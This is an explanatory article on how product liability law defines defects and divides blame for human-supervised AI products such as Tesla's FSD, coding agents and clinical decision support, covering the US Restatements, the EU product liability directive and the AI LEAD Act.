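# What counts as a defect in an AI product that a human is meant to supervise

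## Products sold with a human supervisor

A supervised AI product is one whose maker says a human must monitor or approve what it does. The best-known kind is driver assistance, in which the car steers while the driver watches the road. Other kinds include coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and clinical decision support software, which suggests diagnoses or treatments to doctors and nurses. The overseer is the person whose job is to catch the product's errors.

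These products make errors, and their makers admit it in print. When an overseer misses an error and someone gets hurt, the cause may be a defect in the product, meaning a shortcoming for which the law holds the maker responsible, or the overseer's failure to watch. Often it is some of both. How courts and regulators divide responsibility determines who pays, and it also affects how careful each party is. Makers have less reason to make errors rarer or easier to catch if they can always blame the overseer, and the overseer has less reason to watch if the blame always falls on the maker.

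### Driver, developer, clinician

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. On its customer page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla writes that the system can drive a car "almost anywhere" under supervision, and that it does not replace the owner as the driver. In the owner's manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, Tesla requires a fully attentive driver who can act at any moment. The car can swerve suddenly even on a road that looks ordinary. Tesla lists ten kinds of situation where the driver may have to step in, including construction zones, debris and turns across fast traffic, and adds that the list covers only a fraction of the possibilities.

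Engineers classify such systems on a scale from the standards body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 1, the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2, which includes FSD, it does both while the driver watches throughout. The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE's chart, printed in its magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a person using Levels 0 to 2 is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 up, the person is not driving while the feature is on, though at Level 3 they must take over when the car prompts them.

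SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the level by the role that the design expects of the human and of the machine, not by how well the car drives or what either of them actually does. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on "still has the role of driver". A car can therefore do nearly all the driving and remain at Level 2. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that some Tesla owners use FSD for 95% of their trips, with the person behind the wheel responsible the whole time. "Level 2" is also no evidence that drivers watch the road, because the maker's design sets the role, and the role stays the same however many people neglect it.

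Mercedes-Benz also has a point-to-point assistance system, which it planned to open to early users in some Californian cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Germany's transport ministry called Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, because the driver has to pay attention at all times and stays fully responsible. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company now sells "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe and still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

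A developer supervises a coding agent either by approving its actions before they happen or by reviewing the code afterwards. Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code describes a Manual mode in which the agent starts with permission only to read files. A prompt appears before it edits a file or runs a command that could change the system, and the user can allow the action once or from then on. Anthropic tells users that they are responsible for checking that proposed code and commands are safe before approving them. In auto mode, the user oversees much less because a separate AI model reviews actions in their place and blocks the ones it classes as unsafe, though some actions still bring up a prompt.

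GitHub, which hosts code for software projects, offers both kinds of supervision. Its *Application card* for Copilot agents describes a command-line tool that needs permission before it changes files or runs commands, and a cloud agent that works by itself and then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a person can merge into the shared code or reject. In *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub tells the developer using the agent to check the pull request thoroughly before merging it. If the project requires approvals, that developer's approval does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve the changes.

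The clinician has the most discretion of these overseers, at least on paper. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes the conditions such software must meet. Among other conditions, it must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they use their own judgment rather than rely primarily on the software. One of FDA's examples is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The clinician is meant to weigh that suggestion along with whatever else they know about the patient.

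These jobs differ most in how much time the supervisor has to respond. A developer can leave a pull request open overnight, and a clinician planning treatment for a chronic illness can read the guideline. The driver may have only a second or two, and can't know in advance when that will be.

### Error, defect, misuse and negligence

Four words that people often use interchangeably have different meanings here. Suppose the antibiotic program suggests penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. That suggestion is an error, meaning an output that is wrong, whether or not anyone is legally responsible for it.

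Whether the product also has a defect depends on why the error happened and what the law requires of the maker, which differs between countries. If the allergy was in the patient's record and the program never read that field, the product probably has a defect. If nobody had recorded the allergy, the suggestion was just as wrong and dangerous, but it is hard to name anything the maker should have done differently.

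Misuse is use against the instructions, such as a clinic running the program on newborns when its labelling restricts it to adults. The maker may still be responsible if it had good reason to expect the misuse. Negligence is a failure by a person or company to take reasonable care, whereas a defect is a property of the product. A doctor who signed the prescription without reading the allergy warning on the same screen was probably negligent, and perhaps a maker who skipped the obvious tests was too.

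These categories constantly overlap in supervised products. A driver who looks at a phone with FSD engaged is misusing the product by breaking the manual's instructions, and is probably also negligent. If the maker could foresee this, it may also be something the design should have allowed for. Most of the legal difficulty with supervised products comes from that last possibility.

### Automation bias and oversight on paper

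There are good reasons to expect human supervisors to miss a system's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt came. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that people can over-rely on a system even with contrary evidence in front of them, and argues that this erodes their ability to meaningfully control it. A related problem is complacency, where the supervisor checks the machine too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A ringing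 phone competes in this way for the attention of a driver supervising an automated car.

Tesla seems to address errors of omission in a newer version of its manual. The car has driver monitoring, the sensors and alerts that check whether the driver is attentive. Tesla warns that the monitoring may fail to issue an alert when the driver is inattentive, and that the lack of an alert does not make it acceptable to stop paying attention. The instruction is sensible, but it is doubtful that people will follow it in a car that usually chimes when they look away.

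Oversight is effective when the overseer can catch and correct errors, and nominal when it exists on paper but the overseer has too little time, information, attention or power to do so. The maker's instructions can be identical in both cases, so no one can tell from the instructions alone which kind of oversight a product has.

The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions allows independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for it. Supervised driving would have trouble meeting that standard, since Tesla warns of sudden mistakes that need immediate intervention. Supervisors can also run short of attention even when they have enough time. Anthropic, for example, lets users pre-approve frequent safe commands, and lists this under "prompt fatigue mitigation".

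The supervisor's abilities also matter. Tesla has promoted FSD to older people, with a July 2026 video of a 93-year-old who uses it to visit family and run errands. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, as saying that the people who would gain most from a car that drives itself are often the least able to supervise one. Personal injury lawyers have an interest in saying this, and many 93-year-olds may supervise well. Still, a buyer who wants the system because their reactions are slow is a weak backup for it.

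### What to judge

Much of the disagreement about supervised products is about whether to judge the machine's output alone, the machine together with its alerts and limits, or the machine and the human as one system. The choice can determine whether a court finds the product defective.

Suppose a Level 2 car approaches a junction and does not detect the stop sign. Its driver is looking at a phone. The cabin camera detects this and a chime sounds two seconds before the junction, but the driver does not look up, and the car hits a cyclist.

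If we judge the car only by its output, it failed, because a competent driver would have stopped at the stop sign. Under this test, the maker loses regardless of what the person in the seat did or failed to do. The test is simple, and it seems right for errors that no supervisor could have caught. But it counts every error against the product, even though the maker was open about the fact that it makes errors, and it gives the maker no credit for a good alarm.

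The same crash looks different if the product also includes the camera, the chime, the warnings in the manual and the software's restrictions, such as where the system will switch on and how fast it will go. (These restrictions are negotiable. Lambert reports that the version of FSD approved in the Netherlands could exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, and that Tesla and the German ministry agreed on 10%.) If two seconds is enough to look up and brake, the car did what its maker said it would do, and the driver is at fault. The fault lies with the product if the driver has only half a second. Osmonbekov reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is examining whether drivers had any warning, or adequate time to respond, as part of its investigation of Teslas that ran red lights with FSD engaged.

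Judging car and driver as one system requires the miss rate, the share of the product's errors that the overseer fails to catch, which the other two approaches don't need. Suppose the car fails at 1 stop sign in 10,000, and drivers who rely on it miss 30% of those failures. Together they run 0.0001 × 0.3 of all stop signs, or 3 in 100,000. If the same drivers would run 2 in 100,000 without the system, the product has made them more dangerous at stop signs, even though it handles 9,999 out of 10,000 correctly and its chime works as intended. Both driver and design are then at fault, because the driver was careless and the design predictably produces more crashes of this sort than no system at all. With a miss rate of 10%, the pair would run only 1 in 100,000, and the maker would have a respectable defence.

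Judging a product together with its human supervisor holds the maker responsible for other people's inattention, and may leave drivers with less reason to pay attention. This objection has some merit, but makers already use the combined figure when it suits them. The Tesla page credits FSD (Supervised) with seven times fewer collisions. That figure comes from cars with a human at the wheel, so it benefits from every error a driver caught. It is awkward to count those catches toward the product's safety record and then blame the driver for missing an error. There is a similar tension in GitHub's card, which stresses the importance of considering the technology, the people and the environment together but makes the user responsible for reviewing and validating what the cloud agent produces.

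It also matters who gets hurt. The victim may be the overseer, such as a driver who dies in their own car or a developer whose files an agent deletes. It may be the overseer's customer, such as a patient who takes the wrong drug or someone whose data leaks because a developer merged insecure code. Or it may be a bystander, such as a pedestrian. The overseer has at least had the chance to read the warnings, and Tesla drivers have to accept an agreement in the car before they can switch the system on. Patients usually haven't seen any warnings or agreement, and pedestrians didn't choose the product.

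A real crash in Florida resembled the invented one. According to Electrek, a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, dropped his phone, went through a stop sign and hit a car, which then struck two pedestrians and killed one of them. Tesla argued that the driver was solely at fault. The jury found him mostly at fault but assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla.

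## How product liability law defines a defect and divides the loss

A jury in a product liability case must find that the product was defective before it can divide the blame, as the Florida jury did. A maker isn't liable for an accident just because its product was involved. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, illustrates this with Hammontree v. Jenner, a California case in which a driver had a seizure and crashed into a bicycle shop. Nobody had reason to think anything was wrong with the car, so there were no grounds to sue its manufacturer. Supervised products are harder to judge because the machine often has made an error, and the court must still decide whether that error shows a defect.

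### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law that judges have made case by case. Many courts rely on the Restatements, summaries of the law from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement is not binding until a court or legislature adopts it. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, from 1965, makes a seller liable for physical harm from "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". The vast majority of states have adopted it, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts textbook. This liability is strict, meaning it applies even if the seller took every possible care.

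An official comment defines "unreasonably dangerous" as more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what people in the community commonly know about the product. Courts developed this into the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or foreseeable way.

In 1998 the American Law Institute published the products liability volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which it regards as superseding section 402A. Section 2 of that volume sorts defects into three categories. A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. It has a design defect when "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting that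 design makes the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided such risks, and omitting them makes the product not reasonably safe.

If a factory worker fits a car's driver-monitoring camera crooked, that car has a manufacturing defect. If the camera can't detect a driver's eyes through sunglasses in any car of that model, the design may be defective. If the manual doesn't mention sunglasses, there may also be a warning defect, though warnings have limits in a product whose users stop paying attention.

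Software rarely has manufacturing defects, because every copy is the same. A download can arrive corrupted, but a driving system that misses a stop sign is usually running the code its maker shipped. In that case, the complaint has to be about the design or the warnings.

### Two tests for a design

In the earlier example, a Level 2 car ran a stop sign while its driver looked at a phone. Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury would decide whether an ordinary consumer expects a car sold as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to stop there. A consumer could take "Full Self-Driving" to mean that it will, or "Supervised" to mean that it will not always do so. Much of the test's appeal is that jurors can answer from everyday experience without hearing from engineers. But few people have much experience of these systems, and the experience they do have may mislead them. Someone whose car has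 stopped at the last 9,999 signs will expect it to stop at the next one, even if the manual warns that it may not.

Under the Third Restatement's risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable harm enough to justify its cost. The claimant has to name a change the maker could have made, such as having the alarm sound earlier or keeping the system off on roads with cross traffic, and usually has to hire experts to do so.

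States use different tests for design defects. Most require the claimant to show an alternative design in ordinary cases, but some weigh risk against utility without requiring one. A few rely on consumer expectations alone, and some let the claimant win under either the risk-utility or the consumer expectations test. *Restatement Third, Torts*, a commentary on the Third Restatement, calls the alternative-design requirement by far the most controversial provision in the volume.

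California's supreme court was slow to define a defect. In Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson (1972), the driver of a bread van was hurt when a faulty metal catch broke in a collision and the trays behind him came loose. The court held that he had to prove the van was defective, but not that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. In *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, Green recalls being baffled, when he first taught the subject in 1980, that the court had refused to say more about what a defect was. The court gave a fuller definition in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), under which a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if it caused the injury and the maker cannot prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

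In Tincher v. Omega Flex (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court drew on some principles of the Third Restatement but declined to adopt it. Under that decision, the jury decides whether a product is defective unless reasonable people could not differ on the question. The same driving system could therefore be defective under one state's law but not another's.

### A worked example of the risk-utility test

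In an illustrative example, a fleet of supervised cars makes 1,000 dangerous errors. An error that the driver catches costs nothing, and one that the driver misses costs $1 million. Better driver monitoring would halve the misses and cost $15 million for the whole fleet. Is a car without that monitoring defective?

| Miss rate | Errors missed | Cost of missed errors | Saving from better monitoring | Cost of better monitoring | Result |
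|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million | No defect |
| 3% | 30 | $30 million | $15 million | $15 million | Break-even |
| 10% | 100 | $100 million | $50 million | $15 million | Defect |

The saving is the number of errors, times the miss rate, times the share of misses that monitoring prevents, times the cost of each miss. Setting 1,000 × *m* × 0.5 × $1 million equal to $15 million gives a break-even miss rate *m* of 3%.

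The car in every row has the same software, camera and number of errors. Only the assumption about drivers changes, and it determines the verdict. A maker that insists its customers are attentive is also arguing that it had little reason to spend money on monitoring them.

Under the Third Restatement, a defect must exist at the time of sale, and its risks must be foreseeable. A court therefore can't avoid the miss rate by counting crashes over the following years. A new product has few crashes to count, so the court has to decide what miss rate the maker should have expected, perhaps from experiments on other drivers or from the maker's own testing.

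The other assumptions can matter as much. If most misses happen because the driver has only half a second to react, better monitoring will not halve them, since even an attentive driver would crash. The claimant would then do better to argue for a system that makes fewer errors or that will not switch on at junctions.

### Is this still strict liability?

The calculation closely resembles the one American courts use for negligence. Under Judge Learned Hand's classic 1947 formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*, or *B* < *PL*. The worked example fits this formula as a negligence case, with $15 million as *B* and the avoidable harm as *PL*.

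An old objection is that if a design is defective only when a reasonable company would have chosen a different one, strict liability for designs is really negligence. In 1973 a New Jersey court rejected a jury instruction based on section 402A for a similar reason, holding that a jury asked to weigh the reasonableness of a defect would again be judging whether people had been careful. Judging designs this way removes only part of strict liability for cars and bottles, because their manufacturing defects remain fully subject to it. Software has almost no manufacturing defects, so judging it by design choices leaves very little strict liability.

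Some differences remain. The risk-utility test applies to the product, so the claimant does not have to show which engineer was careless, and the maker cannot defend a bad design by proving that its staff worked hard. In California the maker also has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Still, the objection is largely right about the Third Restatement. A maker who has taken every precaution worth its cost and given adequate warnings will normally win, and the people hurt by the remaining errors must bear the loss or find someone else to sue.

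Some tort scholars would define a defect by malfunction instead. Their argument begins with the definition of a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design. An airbag's design consists of physical triggers, and if it deploys exactly as specified and still injures a passenger, it has not departed from the design. A driving system, by contrast, has safety goals such as "do not crash". If those goals are part of the intended design, every crash is a departure from it, and the maker is strictly liable for all of them, no matter how good the system is. That would penalise companies for building in safety measures. (A maker could reply that the intended design is the software it actually shipped, and that every car runs that software faithfully. On that view there is never a departure.)

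The proposal avoids both results by returning to section 402A and consumer expectations. Under it, a product malfunctions when it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect, so the claimant would not need to show an alternative design. Consumers who have had an adequate warning do not expect a product to be free of risk, so the maker would not have to make a perfect one.

The proposal works better for ordinary products than for supervised ones. Makers of supervised products always warn that their products make errors. If such a warning determines what people expect, hardly any error will count as a malfunction, and the maker will in effect write its own safety standard. The pedestrian at the junction, who never saw the manual, presumably expects the car to stop. Anyone defending the proposal for supervised products has to explain whose expectations count and what makes a warning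 adequate when its readers have only a second to act on it.

### The safety a person is entitled to expect

European law also starts from expectations. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that EU or national law requires. People are entitled to expect what the public at large may reasonably demand, so a maker can't escape liability by showing that its customers expected little. Nor is a Level 2 car defective just because a customer believes it needs no driver.

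Courts must consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists nine of them. One is the product's presentation, including its instructions, which helps a maker who has put "Supervised" in the name. Another is the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which might well include a driver glancing at a phone. Courts must also consider "the specific needs of the group of users" for whom the maker intends the product, which could matter to a company promoting a driving system to people in their nineties. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", its failure to do so is also relevant. This could apply to a program meant to catch drug allergies, and perhaps to a driver-monitoring camera.

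The remaining circumstances are the effect of any ability to learn after sale, the foreseeable effect of other connected products, safety requirements, recalls, and timing. The directive differs most from the Third Restatement on timing. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, the relevant time for assessing a defect is when that control ends, and the manufacturer has control as long as it can supply software updates. A carmaker that assumed a 1% miss rate at launch, and later learned from its own crash data that the rate was 10%, would find it hard to rely on the original assumption. Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot defend itself by showing that the defect was absent at the time of sale if the cause was the lack of an update needed for safety.

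Article 7 does not require a claimant to show an alternative design. A claimant may still point to one, since design is among the listed circumstances, and the cost comparison in the worked example could be persuasive evidence. But a product is not defective solely because a better one, or a better version of its software, exists or appears later.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive eases this burden. Under Article 9, a court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and under Article 10 it must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the damage came from "an obvious malfunction of the product during reasonably foreseeable use", or that the product breached certain safety laws. In technically complex cases where proof is excessively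 difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

The directive's wording leaves open whether a supervised car that runs a stop sign shows an "obvious malfunction". A claimant would say that it clearly does, while the maker would say that a Level 2 system sometimes misses signs, which is why it has a driver. Courts have not yet had a chance to decide the question.

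### How far the member states have got

The directive applies only once a member state writes it into national law, and the deadline for doing so is 9 December 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished as of late summer, twelve other countries had draft legislation, and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

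The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. In Sweden, a bill won committee backing on 19 November, with a vote planned for 25 November, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). The bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the directive's deadline. Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, although it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

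Several countries will very probably transpose the directive late. A person injured in one of them generally can't enforce the untransposed directive against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

The new laws will also differ between member states, even though the directive generally forbids them from being stricter or more lenient. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed an easier threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions in complex cases, which may conflict with the directive. Finland will also keep refusing makers the development-risk defence, as the directive allows. Under that defence, a maker escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It could matter for AI systems that fail in ways their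 developers did not expect.

Cars sold before the cut-off stay under the old rules, so for some years two identical cars may be subject to different laws. A software update that substantially modifies an older car could bring it under the new rules, though lawyers will probably dispute which updates count as substantial modifications.

### Whether software is a product

These rules apply only to products. A car is clearly a product, and its software is part of it. It is less clear whether clinical decision support and coding agents are products, because they may consist only of software, and users may access them only through a network.

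The EU directive's definition of a product includes software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) highlights a passage in the preamble that treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, so the directive allows claims against a company that sells a coding agent but not against a volunteer who publishes one for free.

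American law has no general answer to whether software is a product. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, and extends the term to other things when people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how a federal court in California applied similar reasoning to social media. The judge compared each of a platform's functions with a physical product instead of deciding whether the whole platform was a product. The court declined to dismiss claims about missing parental controls and screen-time limits. Under that approach, a coding agent's permission prompt might count as a product feature, much like the guard on a saw, even if a court hesitated to treat the code the agent writes as a product.

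Sharkey argues that product liability can cope with AI, including systems that keep learning after sale, and that lawsuits bring out information about risks before regulators know enough to write good rules. This is an advantage for supervised products, because their makers usually know far more than anyone else about how often users miss errors. The drawback is that somebody has to be injured before there is a lawsuit.

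Congress could settle whether AI systems are products by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would make every AI system a "covered product". The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system as software capable of "making or facilitating predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions". This definition would cover a program that only suggests an antibiotic and an agent that waits for permission to act.

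Claimants would have four ways to win against a developer:

- the developer did not take reasonable care in the design;
- it did not take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
- the product did not live up to an express promise;
- the product was in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

Under the last of these, the developer would be strictly liable, however careful it had been. The bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative design for claims of careless design, unless the design is manifestly unreasonable, but it does not define a defective condition for strict liability. Courts would still have to choose between the tests, which would reopen the old argument about negligence. As under the Third Restatement, a court could infer a defect from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect.

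The bill places much less liability on the overseer. A "deployer", which includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, takes on the developer's liability if they substantially modify the system or cause the harm by intentionally misusing it. A driver who stops paying attention has probably done neither, though state negligence law could still apply. A deployer can also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or out of the court's reach.

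The bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, signed on in March 2026, according to PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Other bills may follow. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, are preparing legislation on company liability. For now, whether standalone AI software is a product depends on the state and the judge.

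### Proving that the defect caused the harm

A claimant who proves a defect must also show that it caused the injury, starting with whether the harm would have happened without it. This can be hard when the defect is poor monitoring. In the worked example, better monitoring would have prevented half the missed errors. An American claimant usually has to show that the defect more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. The fleet's average therefore isn't enough for any one victim, even when it shows that the design was defective. The victim needs evidence about the particular crash, such as a log showing that the driver looked down for eight seconds and no alarm sounded. The European directive is more generous to claimants, since a court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

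American claimants must also prove proximate cause, which limits liability to harm closely enough connected with the defect, usually harm of the kind that made the product dangerous. A maker avoids liability if it successfully argues that the overseer's conduct was a superseding cause, meaning a later act so independent and unforeseeable that the law treats it, rather than the defect, as the cause of the injury.

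This defence should often fail for supervised products. Under a long-standing rule in the Second Restatement, a later act does not relieve the original wrongdoer of liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the original conduct wrongful. If a design is defective because it does too little about drivers who look away, it would be strange to call a driver's looking away unforeseeable, since the claimant has already proved that the maker should have designed for it. The defence is more plausible if the defect was something else, or if the driver did something extraordinary, like deliberately steering into a crowd.

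### An injured bystander and an injured overseer

When both the maker and the overseer contributed to the harm, most American states use comparative fault. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, as it did in the Florida case. How those percentages affect damages depends on who is suing.

In a hypothetical case, a court finds a Level 2 car defective and assigns 40% of the responsibility to the maker and 60% to the inattentive driver. The victim, either a pedestrian or the driver, has losses of $10 million.

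| Rule | What the maker owes an injured pedestrian | What the maker owes the injured driver |
|---|---|---|
| State with joint and several liability and pure comparative fault | $10 million, with a right to seek $6 million from the driver | $4 million |
| State with several liability and no recovery for a claimant mostly at fault | $4 million | Nothing |
| EU directive, Article 13 | $10 million, with any claim against the driver left to national law | A reduced sum, or nothing |

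Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so the pedestrian has to pursue the driver for the other $6 million. Few drivers have that much money or insurance, so the choice of rule decides whether the pedestrian or the maker bears the risk that the driver can't pay. The Third Restatement leaves this choice to state law. The commentary *Restatement Third, Torts* explains that the products volume defers to local law on causation and on the claimant's own fault. The AI LEAD bill is unclear because it would make a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that each caused, which combines two rules that normally exclude each other.

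Under Article 13 of the European Union's directive, a maker's liability does not shrink when a defect and "an act or omission of a third party" together cause the damage. If the injured person was also at fault, a court may reduce or remove the maker's liability. An inattentive driver is a third party to an injured pedestrian, as is a doctor to a patient who took the wrong drug. The maker therefore can't reduce what it owes the pedestrian or patient by proving that the driver or doctor should have caught the error.

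The defendant can still use the overseer to argue that there was no defect. The Article 7 assessment includes the product's instructions and foreseeable use, so a court might decide that a car with a good alarm and an alert driver provides all the safety that anyone is entitled to expect. An injured driver who defeats this argument, unlike a bystander, must then face the same facts again as a reason to reduce the award.

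There is a decent case for treating the driver and a bystander differently, since the driver chose the product and could have looked up. Elmore v. American Motors (1969) extended strict liability to bystanders in California. The court reasoned that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect a product or avoid it. Making a company pay in full can seem harsh when someone else was mostly to blame, but the company can spread the cost over its prices and may be able to recover part of it from the driver. Judges have also long justified product liability as a way to place losses on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply, which Sharkey calls the "cheapest cost avoider" rationale. In the worked example, the cheapest cost avoider is the maker at a 10% miss rate but may well be the driver at 1%.

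A victim may also want to sue the overseer, or the hospital or company that employs them. In Europe those claims depend mainly on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that existing regulation was enough.

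Article 15 of the directive bars makers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, so a driver who taps "accept" on a touchscreen can still claim for an injury. The directive protects developers less, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. If a coding agent wipes somebody's family photographs, the owner may have a product liability claim, but a company whose production database is wiped has none under the directive. The company must rely on other law, including its contract with the maker, and the contract's terms about who was supposed to review the agent's work may seriously weaken its case.

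## Foreseeable misuse and the limits of warnings

When an overseer misses an error, the maker of a supervised product has an obvious defence:

1. The maker designed the product for use with an attentive person.
2. The maker told the user so.
3. The user was not paying attention.
4. So the harm came from misuse, not from a defect.

This defence is much older than AI. *Uniroyal v. Martinez* concerned a mechanic who tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. In the transcript of the 1996 Texas Supreme Court hearing, a lawyer for the tyre maker, Uniroyal Goodrich, uses a version of the defence, calling this "an obvious misuse of the tire". Goodrich lost, even though its warning was clear and the mechanic had ignored it. The fourth statement does not follow from the first three, even if all three are true.

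### Intended use and misuse

Early American product liability law covered little beyond intended use, which is the use the maker designed and sold the product for. Kenneth Ross, a lawyer who advises manufacturers, describes in *Failure to Follow Warnings and Instructions* (In Compliance Magazine) how courts later made makers responsible for foreseeable misuse too. This is misuse they should have expected, including inattention. A Louisiana statute refers to the handling a maker should expect "of ordinary persons in the same or similar circumstances", and a technical standard for machine tools refers to "readily predictable human behavior".

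Misuse is unforeseeable if the maker had no good reason to expect it. People injured by their own unforeseeable misuse recover no damages, according to the practitioners' guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026). The boundary is vague because almost any accident looks foreseeable once it has happened. One court tried to limit foreseeability by saying it does not extend to "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". Ross notes that similar conduct has counted as foreseeable in one court and unforeseeable in another.

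Reading a text message while driving with a Level 2 system engaged is foreseeable misuse by any of these standards. The maker may even have made the misuse more likely. Ross's examples are a product that is awkward to use as directed and marketing that shows people using it unsafely.

The Third Restatement has no separate misuse defence. Misuse, alteration and modification "are not discrete doctrines" (PropertyCasualty360, 2014). Under comment p to section 2, misuse can matter to whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the harm, and how to divide responsibility. A maker that pleads misuse therefore has to say which of these it is disputing. If the misuse was foreseeable, the maker should have considered it when choosing the design, and the misuse may do no more than reduce the user's award.

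### Warnings and safer designs

Warnings used to protect sellers much more than they do now. Under comment j to section 402A of the Second Restatement, a seller who gave a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that was safe if the user followed the warning was not defective. Applied literally, that rule would let the maker of a car that needs driver supervision win most cases by including one sentence in the manual telling drivers to pay attention.

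Massachusetts's highest court rejected this approach in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), in an opinion by Justice Abrams. Leslie Uloth, a town labourer filling in for a sick colleague, had been collecting rubbish for ten minutes. He started the truck's compactor and lit a cigarette. When he heard the engine speed up, he thought the truck was about to leave and jumped onto the rear step. He lost his balance, and the compactor blade cut off his foot.

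The makers argued that the machine had worked as intended, that the danger was obvious, and that a designer's main duty is to warn. The jury had found no negligent failure to warn, but the court still upheld the verdict for negligent design. Abrams wrote that a warning does not prevent injuries from "instinctual reactions, momentary inadvertence, or forgetfulness", and that some workers must use a dangerous machine or leave their job. If "a slight change in design" would prevent a serious injury, the designer can't just warn of the danger.

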